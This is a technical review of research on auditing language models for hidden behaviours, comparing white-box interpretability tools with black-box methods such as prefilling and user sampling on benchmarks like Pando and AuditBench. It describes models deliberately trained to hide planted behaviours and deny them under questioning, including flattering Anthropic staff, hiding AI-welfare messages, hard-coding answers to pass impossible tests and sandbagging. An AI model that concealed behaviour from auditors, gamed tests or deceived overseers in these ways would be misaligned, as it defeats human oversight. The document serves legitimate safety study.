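Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. An auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer *Y* to a new input *X*. The auditor has a transcript *D* of earlier inputs and answers, an explanation *V* drawn from the model, and perhaps a tool's output *W*. Let *A*₀ be the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could reach without *W*, and *A*₁ the highest accuracy with it. Then

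0 ≤ *A*₁ − *A*₀ ≤ √(*I*/2).

*I* is the conditional mutual information between *Y* and *W*, which is how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. It is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If *I* is 0.01 nats, the gain is at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. If the output adds no information about the answer, both *I* and the gain are zero.

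The proof starts from the probability *q* of a "yes", given everything except the tool's output. The best prediction is the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |*q* − ½|. The tool's output changes *q* to *q*′, which can raise this probability by at most |*q*′ − *q*|. Pinsker's inequality limits |*q*′ − *q*| to √(*K*/2), where *K* measures how far the new probabilities diverge from the old ones. The average of *K* is *I*, and the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most √(*I*/2). The average gain is never negative because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool.

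A small *I* rules out a large gain in accuracy, but the actual gain can be close to the ceiling or far below it, so a large *I* does not guarantee a large gain. Suppose *q* is 50% and the tool moves it to 57% or 43%, equally often. The tool provides about 0.0098 nats, and accuracy rises from 50% to 57%, which is almost the ceiling. Now suppose *q* is 90% and the tool moves it to 97% or 83%, equally often. The tool provides about 0.03 nats, so the ceiling is about 12 points, but accuracy stays at 90% because "yes" is the best prediction either way.

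#### Better use of the same data

The ceiling applies to an ideal predictor that extracts everything from its data, whereas real auditors extract less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the standard mathematical sense it contains as much information as the plain text. But a human reader can't use that information until somebody decrypts the message, even though decryption adds no information.

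Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set of permitted predictors. It is how much access to the data lowers the smallest average prediction error that any predictor in the set can achieve. They measure error by log loss, which is higher when a predictor gave the right answer a lower probability. If the set includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

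A white-box tool can help an agent by making information already in the black-box data easier to use. For example, a ranking of which details of a car affect a decision might show the agent where to look in examples it already had. The agent's accuracy would rise even if an ideal predictor could have worked out the same ranking from those examples, and a better way of analysing them might have helped just as much. A real agent can also do worse with a tool than without it, because irrelevant output can distract it, whereas an ideal predictor would never do worse. A test of uplift therefore needs a baseline that makes good use of the black-box data, and an agent that merely lacks the tool may not do so.

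### How Pando works

Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to remove the elicitation confounder. It consists of 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with about two billion weights, each trained to answer a yes-or-no question according to a hidden rule. The question is whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has five fields with two possible values (such as new or used) and five numeric fields (such as price).

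Each rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which the result of one determines the next. A rule might first check whether a car is new, then compare its price with one threshold if it is and another if it isn't. The depth of the tree, from 1 to 4, is the number of fields the answer depends on. The researchers drew a new tree at random for each model and kept the share of "yes" answers between 40% and 60%.

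They also controlled what a model would reveal about its rule. They trained a third of the models to follow each answer with a true explanation, a third to give only the answer, and a third to give the right answer with a false explanation, citing only fields the rule didn't use. For example, a model whose answer depends on whether logging is on might say it answered "yes" because tool access was enabled.

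The study used 720 models, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three kinds of explanation. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples and required it to follow its rule at least 95% of the time. About one in ten fell short, and the researchers replaced these by retraining with a new seed.

Each audit used 100 inputs, and an agent saw the model's answers to ten of them, chosen at random. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from these examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 inputs. An agent could also receive one extra kind of evidence, either a white-box tool's output on the same ten inputs or an explanation elicited by prefilling the model's reply with its answer and the word "because". No agent could ask further questions, so a tool could not gain an advantage from extra replies.

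### What the tools added

The table shows the average percentage of the remaining answers that each agent predicted correctly. "Examples only" means GPT-5.1 had only the ten examples.

| Evidence or method | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
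| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder with gradients | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search, without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. The 81.8% probably understates what asking could achieve, because the researchers cut each explanation off after ten tokens, too few to state a rule with three or four conditions. When the explanations were false, the agent that relied on them did worse than the agent that had only examples, and it named the falsely cited fields in its rules more often than chance would predict.

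Zhong and colleagues found that the two gradient-based tools helped with every kind of model. The gains ranged from 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points for models with absent or false explanations, and relevance patching gained 6.4 points on models with true explanations. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing did between 2.3 points worse and 0.5 points better than the examples alone.

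#### The tree search

GPT-5.1 did not get everything it could out of the ten examples, so the comparison with "examples only" is not a fair test of uplift. The researchers also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards any that disagree with the ten known answers, and predicts the answer to each new input by a vote among the rest. The program uses neither the model's internals nor its explanations. On models with false explanations, it scored 78.5%, against 78.7% for relevance patching, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

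Relevance patching scored 2.6 points above the best black-box result for models without explanations, 0.2 points above it for models with false explanations, and 2.4 points below it for models with true explanations. The tree search had an unfair advantage because it assumed that the rule was a tree of depth 1 to 4, and a real auditor has no such description of a hidden behaviour. But its result shows that the ten examples contained information that GPT-5.1 had not used. Some of relevance patching's gain could therefore have come from helping GPT-5.1 use the examples better.

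Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in identifying which fields mattered. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that were named. For models without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4%, the tree search 68.0% and the examples alone 61.6%. For models with false explanations, relevance patching had a smaller lead over the tree search, 75.6% to 70.7%. The comparison with the tree search is rough because the search does not name fields as an agent does, so the researchers counted a field as named if it appeared more often than average in the surviving trees.

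#### What the scores tracked

The variance analysis of 80 car-buying models also gives direct evidence that the gradient-based scores contain information from inside the models. These scores depended on whether a field was in the rule far more than the other tools' scores did.

The researchers then measured, for each of the ten fields, how well its score distinguished models that used the field from models that did not. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen score from a model that used the field was higher than one from a model that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.90 for relevance patching, 0.85 for the gradient and about 0.5 for the sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. For a car's colour, the logit lens's result was only 0.22, so its score was usually higher for models that did not use colour.

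Circuit tracing's failure is harder to interpret. The researchers had to filter its large output and cut it to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read it. Useful information may therefore have been lost, or been hard to find in what remained.

### More conditions and more questions

The size of the gain depended on how complicated the rule was. These are the results for models without explanations.

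| Depth of the rule | Examples only | Relevance patching | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 58.2% |

Ten examples are nearly enough for a rule with one condition, so a tool adds little. A rule of depth 4 is a tree with 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six of them untested. Relevance patching still helped the agent identify the right fields at this depth, raising F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%. But the tree also contains 15 separate tests, and knowing which fields matter does not reveal the threshold for each one.

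With only three examples, relevance patching beat the examples alone by just over 10 points for models with absent or false explanations. The gap narrowed as the researchers increased the number of examples, up to 50. So the tool was partly a substitute for asking more questions, which supports the budget claim but not the impossibility claim.

An auditor who could choose the questions would have needed the tool even less. For a rule with one condition, 11 questions are enough to find the field. The auditor asks about one car, then changes each of the ten fields in turn, moving numeric fields from one extreme to the other, to see which change reverses the answer. Deeper rules take more questions because the fields interact. The researchers themselves used a black-box test of this kind to find which fields each model relied on. They redrew a field's value 10,000 times while holding the others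 fixed, and counted the field as relevant if this changed the answer more than 1% of the time.

### An automated search for a better auditor

To see how far the white-box results could improve, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code redesign the auditing agent. Claude Code tried 78 versions over about 25 hours, which cost around $600. When it proposed changing the inputs to see how the model reacted, the researchers told it this was against the rules.

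The final agent combined relevance patching, elicited explanations and a small program that searched for single-field rules. It predicted 82.7% of answers correctly on the car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. On models with false explanations, the figures were 79.5% and 78.7%. More than 45 discarded attempts, including several with sparse autoencoders, produced no new source of useful information. Comparing the final agent with a copy that lacked relevance patching would have tested uplift better, because both would have had the improved black-box methods.

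### How far the results carry over

The tools ranked in broadly the same order in all three scenarios, but the size of the gain varied more. On car-buying models without explanations, relevance patching led the examples alone by 6.3 points when the training inputs varied in wording, by 5.2 when they were lists of fields, and by 2.2 when they all used one fixed sentence pattern.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that auditing a small model with a planted decision tree is much simpler than a real audit. Real behaviours may depend on things that no labelled field describes, and auditors can choose questions based on earlier answers. Accuracy also depends on both the quality of a tool and the agent's skill in using it. Wang and colleagues found that training matters too, because retraining the models changed how well the logit lens worked.

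Zhong and colleagues consider the failures more informative than the successes, because a method that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. That warning is reasonable, but *Pando* is easier for some tools than for others. It suits gradients because each relevant fact is a separate stretch of text, so researchers can add up the scores for that stretch. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts, and *Pando* used ready-made ones from the original Gemma model. An autoencoder that does not reveal whether a car's price affects a decision might still have a feature for the errors of reward models, as the one in Anthropic's auditing game did.

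## White-box and black-box tools on models trained not to confess

The agents in *Pando* could not ask questions, and the hidden rule always concerned ten named fields. An AuditBench agent can talk to its target until its budget runs out, and nobody tells it what kind of behaviour to look for. The targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, about 35 times the size of the *Pando* models.

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others are much narrower. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it treats the task as generating synthetic data. All 56 models show their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama does, even after the training against confession.

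The current figures differ slightly from those in the March release because some of the original models were faulty. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of them, the target had continued past the end of its reply and written the user's next message. Nearly all of these targets had gone through KTO, the stronger training against confession. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. These errors could have distorted the comparison of tools, because one tool works by getting the model to write a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rate with chat alone was about 37% in the March release and is now 35.5%.

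### What each tool gave the agent

Besides ordinary chat, which included the ability to set the model's standing instructions, the agent had either no tool or one of 12.

Three of the black-box tools were prefilling, user sampling (the model writes the user's next message) and text completion (the model continues raw text with no chat markers). Each also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them on the target and returned the results. The agent could give the second model a hint about what to try. The remaining black-box tool was a set of 50 transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that plays out scenarios with a model and scores how concerning or bizarre its behavior is.

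Two of the five white-box tools used steering vectors and returned a normal reply and a steered one side by side. One vector came from the contrast between honest and deceptive replies, and the other from prefilled openings that tend to produce confessions. The other three tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Each gave the agent a fixed report on the target's activations over the same 50 generic questions. The agent could not request a report on a prompt of its own.

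| Added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did much worse than the other white-box tools. The results for the separate training groups imply that all five tools averaged about 35%, the same as chat alone, and that the other four averaged about 38% or 39%. So the typical white-box tool gave a small gain, far below the 16 to 22 points from scaffolding.

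Scaffolding, however, changes both the format of the prompts and how much of the target's output the agent sees. A single call can return 100 replies to varied inputs, far more than the agent would get by chatting. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a scaffolded version of plain chat, so their results cannot separate the effect of the unusual prompt formats from that of volume. An outside auditor limited to chat could not use any of the three winning tools and would be closer to the 35.5%.

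That figure is surprisingly high for models trained not to confess. Commenting on Sheshadri and colleagues' forum summary, a reader who had talked to the researchers explained that the training works well for many behaviours but not at all for others, and that being allowed ten guesses makes success easy. Some behaviours are also visible without a confession. Using chat alone, the agent identified the model that shows strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

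### Results by training recipe

The averages conceal large differences between the four groups of models.

| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess with | Average of the five white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | SFT | Within a point of chat | Modest gain over chat |
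| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

White-box tools clearly helped only on the easiest group, the models that learned from documents and then had the weaker training against confession. Of these tools, the activation oracle and the steering vector built from prefilled openings did best, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But scaffolded text completion succeeded almost twice as often on these models as the average white-box tool. Text completion suits them unusually well, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write another one.

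On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points, or about five runs in 224. A white-box method would be most valuable on these models because they come closest to defeating a black-box audit, but none of the five white-box tools provided a useful gain.

KTO seems to have weakened the tools more than chat. The published rates imply that chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time on models trained with SFT not to confess and 34% on those trained with KTO. Chat relies mostly on observing the behaviour, which the training was meant to preserve. The researchers had also tuned the tools on 12 models, all from the SFT groups, and included those models in the results. Tuning the tools on KTO-trained models might have reduced the drop in their performance there.

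### Two behaviours in detail

One model expresses scepticism about regulating AI, but only when specific legislation comes up. In the version trained on documents and then with SFT, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's report listed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These features led the agent to ask the model about AI policy, and it noticed that the model's doubts about regulation applied only to AI.

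The autoencoder, a white-box tool, gave the auditor a topic, and the auditor found the rest by asking ordinary questions. Other tools supplied the topic more reliably. The auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. Comparing only chat and the autoencoder would have made access to the activations look necessary, even though the two black-box tools did better without it.

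The other model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it and gives everyone else normal feedback. An agent that never claims to work at Anthropic sees nothing odd. None of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which makes the model write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had also been trained with SFT not to confess. Many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from different companies and saw the favouritism.

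This worked on the model trained on conversations, which is a little odd because that training adjusted the weights only to improve the assistant's messages. The model apparently still learned who its users were. The white-box reports may have failed because no Anthropic researcher appears in a generic question, so the activations need not contain anything about one.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

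Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model received all of a tool's output at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour checked whether each piece of output pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

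Agents often neglected a good tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models. With prefilling, agents often supplied an opening that the model would have written anyway, which gained them nothing.

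A noisy tool could also lead an agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but the animal-welfare model in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering hurt performance more, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. It lowered the agent's score on the easiest group of models by 11 percentage points.

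Agents with good evidence still had to think of the right explanation. One model passes impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. For this model, the autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Agents also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

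### Asking about a secret and giving the model a reason to use it

The weak white-box results may also have a cause unrelated to the agent. The reports came from activations on generic questions meant to draw out hidden behaviour, and a model can deflect such questions without computing anything about that behaviour.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and refuses to reveal them. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model, which knew what kind of secret to look for, had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output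 of one tool.

Some of the exchanges were ordinary requests that the model could answer well only by using its secret. On these, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings helped slightly with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other settings they gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor. So the useful information came from what the audited model had learned, not just from giving the auditor more text to read.

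In the other exchanges, the auditor's prompt asked for the secret directly. The white-box tools still helped with the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but much less than the best black-box tools. Prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is:" and having the model write the user's next message each gave success rates above 90% for both secrets. Almost none of the tools worked for the secret word at first, because training had suppressed that particular English word. Prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker white-box results to models refusing without retrieving the secret.

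If the same holds for AuditBench, its white-box tools might do better when the agent can choose which prompts they analyse. For example, a prompt that discusses a bill in Congress should reveal more about a model's attitude to regulation than a question about its goals. But to choose that prompt, the agent must already suspect that regulation matters, and it can then read the model's answer without a white-box tool.

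The secrets were also easier targets than most hidden behaviours. The auditor knew what sort of fact was missing and had a 50% chance of guessing gender correctly. Cywiński and colleagues concede that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special technique. They also report that, in an earlier draft, white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word because the training data contained no unrelated chat.

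### Whether the results count against interpretability

In the forum discussion of AuditBench, one commenter called the results "a meaningful negative update" on top-down interpretability for auditing, which tries to read high-level concepts, such as goals, from a model's activations without first working out its detailed mechanisms. The commenter had expected the comparison to favour white-box tools, because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but had not trained them to resist inspection of their activations. White-box tools still lost their advantage, which the commenter ranked in the worst tenth of the outcomes they had expected. They still thought it fairly likely that such tools would help to detect a model with coherent bad aims, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

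Another commenter agreed but argued that the results should mostly lower confidence in today's best tools and in the progress made so far, because researchers have explored only a small part of what one could do with a model's internals. The commenter accepted that the results also count somewhat against further work of the same general kind.

The two positions are compatible, and the evidence supports the narrower one better. AuditBench tested five tools, three of them restricted to a fixed report on generic questions, so its results do not rule out a better tool. But the claim that auditors need white-box access today has to rest on existing tools, and the results for those are poor. The success of the scaffolded tools weakens the case further because it leaves less for a better white-box tool to add, at least on the models that learned from documents.

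Training against confession may also affect the activations more than the commenter assumed. The training changes the weights, and a model that has learned to deflect questions about itself may no longer compute much about its behaviour when asked such a question. If so, activation readings on those questions would not be independent of the training.

### A stronger investigator

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the experiments began, and it clearly caused some of the failures itself. A stronger agent would probably have understood the feature for competitive programming. Anthropic had also found interpretability tools important when an earlier agent audited the model trained to please reward models. However, that agent could also search the training data, and it audited only one model.

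A stronger agent would also use the black-box tools better. It could write its own varied prefills instead of relying on a helper, which would bring the plain tools' performance closer to that of the scaffolded ones. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. So the ranking would change only if the white-box reports contained much evidence that Haiku had missed.

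One test of a newer white-box tool suggests that its output may contain little evidence of a KTO-trained model's behaviour. The LessWrong post *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* applied natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to the AuditBench models without an agent. A language model then tried to guess each model's behaviour from the descriptions. With one way of choosing which tokens to describe, its success rate was 0.40 for models with no training against confession, 0.31 after SFT and zero after KTO. When a judge who already knew the behaviour looked for evidence of it, the score fell from 0.177 to 0.082 after KTO. A better investigator could not do much with descriptions in which even an informed judge finds so little. However, the test used only five runs per model, and an agent that could choose the prompts might have got more from the same tool.

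Other white-box tools have improved since AuditBench. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that changing how activation oracles are trained raised their score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The largest single gain came from training on different conversations. This supports the view that today's tools can still be improved, although the benchmark measures the quality of the oracle's answers, not whether an audit succeeds.

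### Methods that change the weights

The best later result on AuditBench came from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose method changes the model instead of reading its activations. The researchers made about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make any of these versions describe its own habit when asked. Finally, they used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor attaches the adapter to a new model and asks the model about its behaviour.

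With the standard AuditBench agent, the adapter reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Scaffolded text completion alone now reaches 58.0%, so the comparison figures seem to predate the correction of the KTO models. On the corrected models, the adapter's lead could be smaller or disappear.

The adapter also revealed some hidden behavior in models from earlier auditing games. A Llama copy of the model trained to please reward models disclosed 16 of the 52 reward-model errors with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated its underlying aim. With the adapter, the two sandbagging models from the UK AISI game claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies. The rate for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag, was 15.8%, so a single such claim is only weak evidence.

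Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on the model that the AuditBench targets were derived from, which an outside auditor may not have. When the model used to train the adapter already had the hidden behaviour, the rate of correct descriptions dropped from 22–26% to 8–10%. The method counts as white-box because it adds to the model's weights, but it is closer to a very effective form of elicitation, since the model answers in plain text and nobody has to interpret its activations.

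Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use learning speed as the signal. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a random fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer adjustable weights to show it everywhere. If *e*(*p*) is the strength of the behaviour after training a fraction *p* of these weights, the measure is

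*R* = *e*(*p*)/*e*(1).

A value near 1 means the small fraction did almost as well as all of them. If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten prefilling and persona attacks, with 100 replies each, failed to distinguish these models from innocent controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours. A weight-changing method therefore succeeded where a set of strong black-box techniques failed. However, the failure covers only those ten attacks, and an auditor who thought to mention the lack of review would have seen the behaviour.

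The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their unmodified base model, Qwen3-14B. All seven were trained on conversations and then with KTO, the combination on which the tools did worst in the Llama versions. The training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not show it directly. For example, those for the model opposed to AI regulation were texts dismissing internal safety checks and urging the rapid release of advanced models.

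This is encouraging, but the task was easier than an AuditBench audit. Kane and colleagues selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they knew which behaviour to test for. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method can test a suspicion that an auditor already has, and a developer could use it to test several suspicions in turn, but it does not generate new ones.

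### Comparing outputs with those of a reference model

Comparing a model with a reference model can help an auditor to generate suspicions, and the comparison does not have to involve either model's weights or activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding systematic differences between pairs of models, using their replies to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and a program groups similar differences and summarises each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the replies, and a program looks for features that are active more often on one model's text.

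The autoencoder uses activations from the reader model, not the audited model, so both methods are black-box. The study therefore tested whether an interpretability tool analyses text better than a language model does, and it found little overall advantage. The two methods had similar accuracy on 500 new prompts. The language model tended to describe behaviour in general terms, while the autoencoder picked out details. For example, the autoencoder method reported more pipe characters and hyphens when a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

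Both methods also found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The hypothesis identified the right model whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the trained model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

Neither found the hidden assumption in the model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to treat every user as a woman. They instead reported shorter and less detailed replies, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later checked the replies and found that the model had never stated the assumption, and that few of the prompts gave it a reason to. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. The experiments by Cywiński and colleagues support this, but prefilling also revealed the user's gender in those experiments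 more than 90% of the time. The comparison failed because the prompts did not bring out the behaviour, and an auditor could fix that with different prompts as well as with different access.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML paper from 2026, compares a white-box method with a black-box one on AuditBench itself. The white-box method subtracts the reference model's weights from the audited model's. Any matrix of differences, Δ, equals a sum of simple patterns ordered by size:

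Δ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a pattern, and each *u* and *v* is a direction of length 1. The method keeps only the largest pattern, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the planted behaviour there. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, but stayed near the baseline on models that had learned it from conversations.

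The black-box method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and the original model's. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Ordinary sampling would still almost never produce the word, but the comparison reveals a hundredfold increase, and amplifying it can make the word appear in the text. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the white-box method, and it also worked with a safety-prompted reference in place of the original model. It requires the model's token scores, so Casper and colleagues would class it as grey-box, and many customers could not use it. But it doesn't require weights or activations, and an auditor who could use it would have gained little from also comparing the weights of these models.

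### False alarms

Every AuditBench target has a hidden behaviour, and the agent makes ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The success rates therefore do not show how often an agent with a given tool would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests how serious this problem could be. A language model acting as auditor read 50 of a model's answers to questions about itself, and either described the model's hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. When the questions were direct and the answers came from the unmodified Llama 70B, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 8% of the time. With different standing instructions for the model, the figure rose to about 50%. When the auditor was wrong, it usually invented a vague goal of maximising user engagement, which could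 describe almost any chatbot.

Introspection adapters have the same weakness. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives, and when they attached the adapter to the original Llama, many of the habits the model described came from the adapter's own training examples. A tool that makes a model more likely to report faults can raise the AuditBench score even if it also makes models report faults they don't have. Running the same agent on unmodified models would show how much of each tool's gain remains after counting false positives against it.

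## Behaviour that nobody planted

Most of the tests so far used behaviour that researchers planted. A developer auditing a new model is looking for behaviour that arose in ordinary training, and a tool that finds planted behaviour may not find this kind.

Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave concepts in a model's activations that are unrelated to the text. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word often represents that word even when the conversation has nothing to do with it. An auditor can therefore list the concepts active at the start of the model's reply and pick out any that don't appear in the text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen et al.) argues that behaviour from ordinary training usually involves no such unrelated concept. Its cause is typically something in the prompt, such as a misleading word, so a tool that reports the word only repeats what the auditor can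 already read.

Unplanted behaviour is also hard to score. In an auditing game, researchers compare the auditor's answer with the behaviour they planted, but they have no known answer to compare with when nobody planted the behaviour. They can still test predictions that follow from an explanation. If someone says that a certain phrase caused a reply, removing the phrase should change the reply, and anyone who can query the model can check whether it does.

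### How CHIVE works

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) around this idea. The procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Sampling: the target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, the public collection of real chats.
2. Screening: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single reply. The question then stays fixed, so that later counts are comparable.
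3. Counterfactual edits: an investigator agent changes something in the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them meant to rule out rival explanations.
4. Verification: a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The researchers kept investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

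In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short animation script. The script contained a function that multiplied a random number between 0 and 1 by a parameter called "max", rounded down, and added a parameter called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 replies misstated it. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

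The other experiments suggest that Gemma relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. With the names "upper" and "lower", it was wrong about 57% of the time. Showing it the function without the rest of the script made no real difference (93% wrong), so the surrounding code was not the cause. A comment explaining what each parameter did reduced the error rate only to 73%.

Editing the prompt can also correct a model's account of its reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. After the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 replies.

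### What the tools added

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test white-box tools. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

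A language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also call one white-box tool up to five times. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
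|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict a second target, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or the number of tokens the tools read changed the Gemma scores by between −0.012 and +0.004. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain.

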